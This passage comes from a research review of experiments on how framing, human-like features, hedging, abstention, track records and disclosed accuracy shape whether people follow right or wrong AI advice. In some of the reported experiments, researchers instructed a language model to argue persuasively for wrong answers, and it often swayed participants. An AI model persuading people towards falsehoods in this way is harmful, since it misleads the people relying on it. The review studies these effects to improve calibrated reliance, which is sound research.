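In the first experiment, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 among everyone else. The companion group gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones such as feeling tired. The overall difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard.

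Seeing more of a mind in language models did not make people trust them more. Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). In contrast, Flathmann and colleagues' participants trusted the teammate more than the tool. The two results could both hold if people take "teammate" to mean someone who is good at a job and "companion" to mean someone who is pleasant to talk to, but no experiment has tested that explanation directly.

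The second experiment tested reliance, with 604 new participants, about 150 for each video and 152 with no video. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether all people are born with fingerprints. An answer of about 100 words from a fictional language model called "Theta" appeared with each question. Chen and colleagues varied these answers in two ways:

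- Half of Theta's answers were correct and half were wrong.
- Half were logically consistent and half contradicted themselves.

Each participant saw two answers of each of the four types. One correct but inconsistent answer stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies run diving tours. Chen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of questions on which a participant's answer matched Theta's. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing Theta's, so some matches were coincidental.

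The videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants agreed with Theta on 75.8% of questions after no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video (p = 0.49). Each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

However, the machine video did change which answers people followed. Machine viewers agreed with 87% of consistent answers and 57% of inconsistent ones, compared with about 84% and 64% for the other three groups combined, calculated from the published averages. A contradiction reduced the odds of agreement by about 65% among people who saw no video and by about 81% among machine viewers. The difference between those two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004) and would remain significant after a correction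 for testing three videos. Neither of the other videos clearly changed how people responded to contradictions.

In most cases, expert and AI labels seem to have made people more willing to follow advice in general. Machine viewers, by contrast, agreed with Theta about as often as everyone else but were more sensitive to a flaw in its answers. Calibrated reliance requires this kind of change, provided that the flaw is a sign of error.

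In this experiment, half of the answers were correct, whether they were consistent or inconsistent. Someone who can't tell which answers are right will get 50% of the questions right on average, whether they accept 57% of the answers or 64%. Accordingly, across the whole experiment, participants were right on about 45% of questions with both consistent and inconsistent answers. Nothing in the results indicates that the machine video made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

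Participants in general were poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. They agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer, and they suspect that many participants already held mistaken beliefs, which Theta's wrong answers confirmed. This would explain why participants did slightly worse than chance.

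The machine message might help with real language models if their inconsistent answers are wrong more often than their consistent ones. Suppose that 90% of a model's consistent answers and 40% of its inconsistent answers are correct. At the rates in the experiment, machine viewers would get about two percentage points more of the consistent questions right than the other groups, and about one point more of the inconsistent ones. That would be a small improvement from a five-minute video. The message would not reduce errors in fluent, consistent answers, and machine viewers might accept slightly more of those errors.

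It is also unclear whether the machine video worked by lowering Theta's status. The video taught people how language models produce text, which may have made them quicker to notice a contradiction or take it seriously. The tool video encouraged no more respect for Theta than the machine video did, yet it had no clear effect on how people treated inconsistent answers. An experiment could separate the two explanations by calling the model a machine without explaining how it works, or by explaining how it works while calling it a companion.

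### Whether attributing a mind makes people follow an AI

If people follow an AI more because they think it has a mind, the companion video should have increased reliance. Chen and colleagues found a hint of such a link. Participants who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacities made no detectable difference. But thinking that a model can reason and knows things is close to thinking that it is competent, so these participants may have agreed more only because they expected Theta to be accurate.

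The link between ratings of cognitive capacities and agreement is weak, even if it is causal. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. The companion video raised these ratings by roughly half a point in the first experiment, which would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. The second experiment was too small to detect a change of that size.

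Using the model also seemed to weaken the effect of the companion video. People who had watched the video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they gave their ratings before answering the questions with Theta, and at 5.41 if they gave them afterwards. Theta contradicted itself half the time, so using a more reliable model might not have lowered the ratings.

Giving an AI a face can also suggest that it has a mind. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in Japan to make 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three topics: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, read predictions and explanations from three AI advisors, and answered again. Each advisor was right 70% of the time. In the human-like version, the advisors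 had photographs of human faces, personal names and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that these features made the advisors seem more likely to have intentions, emotions and personalities.

The table shows how often participants switched to the view of the majority of the advisors after first disagreeing with it.

| Topic | Right advice accepted, plain advisors | Right advice accepted, human-like | Wrong advice accepted, plain advisors | Wrong advice accepted, human-like |
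|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 65% | 64% | 62% | 57% |
| Reoffending | 43% | 46% | 32% | 26% |
| Dating | 48% | 55% | 42% | 44% |

None of the differences between plain and human-like advisors is statistically significant, including those in overall accuracy. The gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice was slightly wider with human-like advisors on all three topics. If real, this would mean people were better at telling right advice from wrong with those advisors. But each group had only about 30 people, who varied widely, so the experiment was likely to detect only differences of around 20 percentage points or more. Tsuchiya and Baba also compared the human-like group with participants from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

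Participants responded far more strongly to whether the advisors agreed. On the income questions with plain advisors, they accepted 90% of right advice and 79% of wrong advice when all three advisors agreed, compared with 46% and 40% when one dissented. Unanimity is reasonable evidence that advice is right, but it mostly made participants more willing to follow both right and wrong advice.

Participants' opinions differed significantly with human-like advisors in two of 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. Participants with human-like advisors felt more strongly that their income predictions were their own decision, and they were more inclined to think that the AI could save them effort on the dating predictions.

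Attributing a mind to an AI can also give people a reason to resist it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. A language model suggested up to ten words at a time, which writers could accept by pressing a key. Some participants had first seen charts of the AI's "values", such as how important family, work and religion were in its life. Gao and colleagues made the charts from the model's answers to 15 questions from an international survey.

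The researchers measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI. This share was 36% for people who saw no charts and 24% for people who saw the charts right after a short demographic survey. Reliance fell in both countries, although Indian participants started out using much more AI text than Americans. Participants in two other groups answered the same 15 questions about themselves, then saw the AI's values either alone or next to their own. These groups relied on the AI somewhat less than the group that saw no charts, but the differences were not significant.

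The evidence is weaker than the drop from 36% to 24% suggests. People who saw no charts answered the 15 questions before writing, while the group with the clear reduction answered them afterwards, so the questions could have produced part of the difference. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The experiment can't show whether the charts improved calibration, because a suggestion about someone's favourite food can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can. Participants whose social values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. That could be a sensible response to a writing assistant with a different outlook, but Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so participants were probably becoming warier of the assistant in general.

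Together with the companion video, this makes it doubtful that attributing more of a mind to an AI always affects reliance in the same way. The effect probably depends on which mental capacities people attribute to it. Knowledge and reasoning are reasons to follow an advisor, but if it has values of its own, that may be a reason to be careful, and a capacity for feelings has little bearing on a question about fingerprints.

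### Machines that give orders

People normally expect to do as a supervisor tells them, but don't feel obliged to go along with a teammate who is wrong. To study whether this extends to robots, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) at SWPS University in Poland gave people a dull task with either a person or a humanoid robot in charge, in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance under human and humanoid robot supervision*. According to SWPS University, obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

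On a dull task, a supervisor can know little that the worker doesn't, so people probably didn't obey the robot because they thought it was an expert. It is less clear how much the robot's position mattered, because people who agree to take part in an experiment usually do most of what it involves anyway. The slower work suggests that people may comply with a machine that has formal authority without giving their full effort.

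In an earlier experiment, *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would follow orders to hurt someone when the orders came from a human or a humanoid robot. It used a milder version of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s procedure, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Many of Milgram's participants continued to the end. In the 2023 experiment, Science in Poland reports, two people in each group withdrew, all in the late stages. Such small numbers can't rule out a moderate difference between robot and human, but most participants obeyed the robot even when the order was apparently to hurt someone.

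Neither experiment measured whether people follow wrong advice. Someone who takes advice is unsure of a fact and thinks the advisor may know it. Milgram's participants did not need a fact from the experimenter, and many doubted that they should continue. Such obedience looks more like social deference or shifted responsibility than like using status as a cue to accuracy.

The participants knew that a university was running the experiment, so they could have assumed that the university would take responsibility for whatever happened, even though nobody can hold a robot to account. Testing a robot that gave the same orders without an institution behind it would show how much of the obedience was due to the robot itself.

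These experiments also used physical robots in the same room as the participant, and text on a screen may influence people less. Tsuchiya and Baba, whose advisors had faces but no rank, suggest that an AI presented with expert-like authority might create stronger pressure to conform, but they leave the question to future research. Experimenters could test this by presenting the same AI as a "senior reviewer" to some people and an "assistant" to others, telling both groups that the title does not reflect skill, and including enough wrong advice to measure how often each group accepts it.

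## Experiments on how confident the AI sounds and whether it declines to answer

The confidence an AI expresses, unlike a title such as "senior reviewer", can vary from answer to answer, so it could help people decide which to follow.

### What calibrated confidence would mean

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines miscalibration as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. What counts as a match depends on how the AI conveys its confidence.

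Confidence is easiest to check when the AI states it as a probability. Of the answers an AI gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Researchers often measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by grouping answers by stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the differences.

Hedging words have no fixed numerical meaning, so a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" is calibrated if answers that begin with it are right about as often as readers think it implies. To isolate the effect of such phrases, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the response.

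Long or fluent answers suggest confidence even when the AI doesn't say how sure it is. Language models can write fluently about almost anything, so a longer or more polished answer isn't necessarily more likely to be right. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes inaccurate answers written in "polished, hyper-confident language".

If an AI sometimes declines to answer, answering is also a signal of its confidence. Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses C, and declining does neither. Answering then has a positive expected value only if the probability of being right is above C/(G + C), which is 50% when G and C are equal. An AI that never declines gives users no such signal. In an Engadget article on how seldom advanced chatbots admit ignorance, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo said of them, "They are answering almost everything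 these days."

Calibration alone doesn't help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence, like a title, is the same for every answer. Confidence must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* tested its model of this property in an experiment where people used an AI's predictions and confidence scores to help them pick the most common colour in a noisy animation of dots. It concludes that people make better decisions when the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

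### How well an AI has to target its hedges

A short calculation shows when hedging helps. Suppose people accept a share a of an AI's plain answers and a smaller share b of its hedged ones, and have no other way to tell right from wrong. The AI hedges on a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones. Then:

right answers accepted = a − (a − b)R

wrong answers accepted = a − (a − b)W

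difference = (a − b)(W − R)

The difference measures discrimination, which depends on how strongly people react to a hedge and how much more often the AI hedges when it is wrong. The table assumes yes-or-no questions on which people accept 80% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones.

| The AI hedges on | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time |
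|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 80% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 45% of right and 55% of wrong answers | 62% | 58% | 52% | 58% |
| 20% of right and 70% of wrong answers | 72% | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| Only wrong answers, and all of them | 80% | 40% | 70% | 76% |

Poorly targeted hedges mostly make people follow the AI less, which does little harm if the AI is often wrong but serious harm if it is usually right. Even the fairly well-targeted hedges in the third row do slightly more harm than good when the AI is right 80% of the time.

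*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-targeted and poorly targeted hedges. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece. Those who saw only the AI's original message, without the board, accepted 78% of wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones.

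Another group read messages that described the chosen piece precisely, and the experimenters added a hedge to the messages for placements they knew were wrong. This group accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones. The hedges produced more of the improvement than the precise descriptions did.

In ordinary use, no researcher marks an AI's errors, so Poelitz and colleagues also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge where the probabilities were widely spread. By this measure, a random wrong placement was more uncertain than a random right one only about 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With a signal this weak, hedges would typically be no more than about ten percentage points more common on wrong answers than on right ones, as in the second row of the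 table. Participants deferred to these hedges but didn't make better decisions.

The models also rarely expressed uncertainty without being asked. Three models, the most recent of them GPT-5.5, asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions and acted on most of the instructions they were least certain about.

### What models know and what users pick up

For some tasks, there are better signals of whether an answer is right, but users don't always see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the probability that a language model internally assigned to its answer with people's estimates of whether the answer was right. Participants saw only the question, the model's answer and its explanation.

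Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a random right answer received a higher rating than a random wrong one. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The study used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

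In a second experiment, the models expressed low, medium or high confidence in explanations of different lengths. People's ratings closely followed the confidence expressed. Much like a flattering title, a longer explanation also raised ratings without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

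The experimenters had varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. To simulate a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately, they then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the model's true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, people's own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. With four options, people who learn that an answer is doubtful still don't know which of the other three is correct. A good confidence signal can help people recognize when not to rely on the model, but it improves their decisions only if they have a better alternative.

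An AI's confidence also affects how sure people are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the AI was right made a smaller difference (5.8 versus 5.7). Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how confident people were overall.

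People seem to adapt to differences between advisors. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisors. Some advisors were more accurate than the participant and others less, and they differed in how overconfident or cautious they were. The researchers call participants' use of the advice adaptive but suboptimal, because participants benefited less from it than they could have.

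### Hedges that prompt people to check

A hedge can help even when it is poorly targeted, if it leads people to check the answer. In an early experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with an AI that was right on four, and they could follow its links or search the internet. For one group, some of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…". For another, some began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but…".

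| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced the odds of accepting right and wrong answers by about 30% each, which is what a general increase in caution would produce. The acceptance rate, however, seems to have fallen more for wrong answers than for right ones. The impersonal hedge reduced the odds of accepting right answers more than the odds of accepting wrong ones.

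Comparing whole groups gives a result more favourable to hedging. People in the first-person group accepted about as many right answers as people who saw no hedges, and clearly fewer wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly summarise this experiment as showing that hedging did not improve accuracy. Checking may explain the gain, since people in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. The separate figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis. People with no AI did about as well as the first-person group, with 74% accuracy.

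More detailed information about uncertainty doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions, again with an AI that was right on half of them. All participants read the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

- One score for the whole answer.
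- A score for each step of the reasoning, in a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments.
- Shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, and they made people less confident in their own final answers. The diagram also led people to check less through links and internet searches. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Since the AI was right half the time, the rise in agreement without a reliable rise in accuracy suggests that the shading led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

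One possible reason is that the shading measures how predictable a word is, not whether a claim is true. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, or give a high probability to a common misconception. A detailed display may also look like the result of a careful check and so discourage people from checking for themselves. Villavicencio and colleagues chose displays to reflect current methods rather than for the quality of their signals, so a more accurate display might have worked better.

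### When the AI sometimes declines

An AI can also withhold doubtful advice instead of hedging it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the way people respond to the advice they do get. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with four or five options, two of which were good. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then switch.

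One group read that the AI would advise on every decision. The other group read that it would advise only when its advice was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two randomly selected decisions in the middle of the session. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
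|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI declined to answer, people who considered themselves experts became more receptive to its later advice. Other participants became less receptive, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses is better established (p = 0.016). The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they responded when the AI declined, so the effect depended on how expert they thought they were.

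Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. In their account, confident people have to reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion, so they get a rest when the AI occasionally declines to answer, while less confident people lose help they wanted. Consistent with this, ratings of mental burden on a five-point scale fell from 2.64 to 2.14 among self-perceived experts and stayed at 2.81 among everyone else.

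But in the researchers' own analysis, experts' acceptance rose by about 15 percentage points in total, and the lighter burden explained only 2.3 of them. Participants rated their burden after making all the decisions, so their willingness to accept advice may have influenced the rating.

The silences seem to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted the AI's advice. Among self-perceived experts whose first answer was poor, those with the selective AI accepted 61% of its advice before its first silence and 67% afterwards. Over the same period, those who always received advice went from accepting 57% of it to 41%.

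The AI that always advised also disagreed with participants more. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended the other good option to people who had already chosen a good one, and confident participants may have grown tired of being contradicted. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance of advice, but they tested this only on the self-perceived experts in one group.

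The experiment provides little evidence about discrimination, because the AI's advice was always sound and its silences were random. Experts' acceptance increased more when their first answer was poor than when it was already good, but chance could easily explain this difference.

A developer would want an AI to decline where it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on the hardest fifth of cases. If it declines those, it will be right on 90% of the rest, and people should follow it more, but they will have to decide the hardest cases alone. If it declined at random instead, confident users would defer to it just as much, even though its answers would be no more accurate than before.

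### When an answer is always available

An AI that always answers may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to a language model's answers.

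The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so the experiments show what happens when people have access to bad advice, not how AI affects accuracy in general. Several stronger models frequently answered most of the same questions correctly.

In one experiment, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses (including blanks) from 44% to 3%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when nothing was at stake. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the bad advice eliminated at least two thirds of the correct answers they would have given without it.

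Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the questions were chosen to fool the AI, and someone used to chatbots usually getting simple facts right could reasonably have expected a good answer. The results are better evidence that people couldn't recognise these errors than that they were irrational to trust the AI.

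Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first two experiments in the table, people could choose whether to see the AI's answer. In the third, it appeared automatically. A reminder of the payments accompanied every question in the second and third experiments.

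| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
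| AI shown automatically, reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With money at stake, people who had the AI gave more correct answers in every experiment, and in the two experiments with reminders they also declined more often. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The researchers found no sign that access to the AI weakened the effect of money on declining, though they had expected it to.

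Most of the problem remained despite the incentives. With equal gains and losses, a participant should decline to answer whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. In the second experiment, people with the AI were right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 76%, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without it lost about 3 cents. Confidence hardly changed. Where the researchers measured it, people with the AI averaged 74 when money was at stake and 76 when it wasn't.

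None of these experiments varied how confident the AI sounded or let it decline to answer, so they don't show whether people would have been more willing to hedge or say "I don't know" if the AI had done so. They also can't show whether incentives made people better at telling right advice from wrong, because almost none of the AI's advice was right and consulting it less was bound to help.

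## Experiments on correcting misplaced reliance

People who overrate or underrate an AI might correct the mistake by seeing how its advice turns out, reading how accurate it is, or following a procedure that makes them think before accepting its answer. Any of these could help people choose which advice to follow, but it could also just replace over-reliance with under-reliance. To tell which has happened, researchers need to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

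### Learning from outcomes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an advisor's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. The advisor was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. On the final question it always contradicted the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

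In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, which they had felt unsure about, they switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two and 61% if it had been right in none. In the second experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers, and the model's record made little difference to the rates, which were 90%, 88% and 89%.

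In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows the rates of over-reliance, meaning how often students gave up their correct answer.

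| Form of advice | Feedback | Model had always been right | Model had never been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who talked with the model clearly distinguished between a good record and a bad one only when they received feedback. Without it, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Feedback reduced over-reliance on the model with the bad record but increased it on the model with the good record, so the average was almost the same with feedback (44%) as without (43%). Students had reason to follow the model with the good record, since it had just been right four times, including twice when it contradicted them. But a good record, like a truthful title, also makes people more likely to accept the advisor's next mistake.

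The model never gave right advice on the final question of that experiment, so under-reliance could not occur there. In the first experiment, about half of the final advice was right, and the published percentages are enough to calculate both error rates. Students rejected 6% of right advice and accepted 96% of wrong advice from the model that had always been right. The figures were 13% and 71% for the model that had been right half the time, and about 50% and 75% for the model that had never been right. Each figure comes from two dozen people at most, so the details are unreliable, but the bad record seems to have increased under-reliance at least as much as it reduced over-reliance.

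Students without feedback noticed some errors. On the first four questions of the second experiment, which they felt confident about, they switched to the never-right model's answer in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right model. Yet resisting many false arguments did not make them more suspicious on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

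This ability to resist false arguments also depended on people's confidence. Across the four experiments, when participants had been 90% confident in their first answer, language models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was only about one point. People probably consult an AI most often about things they are unsure of, where this ability is weakest. Even when people were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time.

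These results are less encouraging than those of the older research in which judges recognised very bad advisors without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that those judges received numerical estimates, which can be plainly absurd. Bad advice is not so obvious when the choice is between two plausible options, especially when the advice comes with a fluent argument.

The model's errors affected participants' opinions of it more than they affected participants' decisions. In the first experiment, students rated the never-right model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it 61% of the time. In the second, students correctly estimated that the always-right model had made fewer mistakes than the others, but followed all three equally. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and people with more at stake might have acted on their doubts more often.

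### Language models and human advisors with the same record

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback, and the advisor had been right either every time or half the time. Across all five questions, including those where the advisor agreed with them, participants' final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human advisors' 65% of the time.

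Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor", so this experiment did not test labels. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked with the language model identified it as an AI. Of those who had talked with a person, 53% also thought it was an AI, which is about what guessing would produce. People who mistook a human for an AI followed that advisor about as often as those who did not (51% and 47%). Believing the advisor was an AI therefore seems to have made little difference in itself, although people stated this belief only at the end and the comparison is small.

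The advisors' messages differed much more. The language model's were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when arguing for a true answer, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. For example, one human advisor supported a correct answer about a balloon by claiming that helium defies gravity.

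On the final question, where the advisor always disagreed, the errors were as follows.

| Advisor | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 22% | 63% |
| Human | 35% | 33% |

People rejected less correct advice from the language model than from humans, but they accepted nearly twice as much wrong advice from it. They may also have been worse at telling the model's correct advice from its wrong advice. They accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice by 15 percentage points for the model and 32 for humans, but the difference between those gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

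Only the language model clearly benefited from a good record. Participants followed it on the final question 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been half right. For human advisors, the rates were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish. People may expect software to behave consistently and so treat its past accuracy as a better guide to its future accuracy. The human advisors also often knew little about the answer they had to defend, and participants may not have given them credit for being right when they explained it poorly.

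### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

A bad experience can also lead people to give up on a good advisor. The best-known evidence is a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, a person make forecasts, both or neither, and then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

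The newer experiments partly support this. A half-right record hurt the language model far more than it hurt human advisors, and Bogert and colleagues had also found signs that people penalize algorithms more harshly for bad advice. But participants still accepted more than half of the language model's final answers after seeing it fail twice in four questions, and 80% when they had been unsure at first.

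Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one forecaster in advance, so a general loss of faith in the algorithm led directly to its rejection, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants could consider each new argument, and a persuasive one could overcome their doubts. The right response also differed, because rejecting an algorithm that forecasts better than a person is under-reliance, but doubt is justified when an advisor has been right on only half of a set of two-option questions, which is no better than a coin toss.

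A user who happens to see an AI's rare mistakes first could end up trusting it less than someone who sees the same mistakes later. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail from the beginning were less inclined to follow it later. To avoid this, they kept all errors out of the first ten cases of their own experiments.

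### Disclosing the AI's accuracy

Outcome feedback is often late or missing, but a developer can test an AI in advance and publish its accuracy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested whether disclosing accuracy protects people from poor advisors. Participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They picked the real person in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's picks and could switch to them. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five cases, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only some participants learned the AI's accuracy.

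When the AI was 20% accurate and its accuracy was hidden, participants finished with fewer correct picks than they had made alone. Disclosing the accuracy prevented this loss. With the 40% advisor, participants did not improve on their own answers whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the 60% advisor, they improved either way and relied on it about equally. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this pattern to people assuming that the AI was fairly good, so that disclosure changed their behaviour only when it contradicted that assumption.

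Their main findings concern overall accuracy, which combines two errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. With the 20% advisor, a participant who rejected every pick would avoid four wrong picks and miss one right one, so accuracy can recover even if people cannot tell which pick is right. Disclosure is still useful, because ignoring such an advisor is usually correct. For an advisor that is right more often, publishing a low accuracy figure would lead people to reject more good advice.

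An AI's stated accuracy doesn't influence everyone equally. In an experiment reported in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people read a short summary of a call between a company's managers and analysts, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. The experimenters then showed them an AI's prediction and told them, at random, that the AI was 51% or 80% accurate. The table shows how often people switched when the AI contradicted them, with right and wrong predictions combined.

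| Confidence in own prediction | Stated accuracy 51% | Stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

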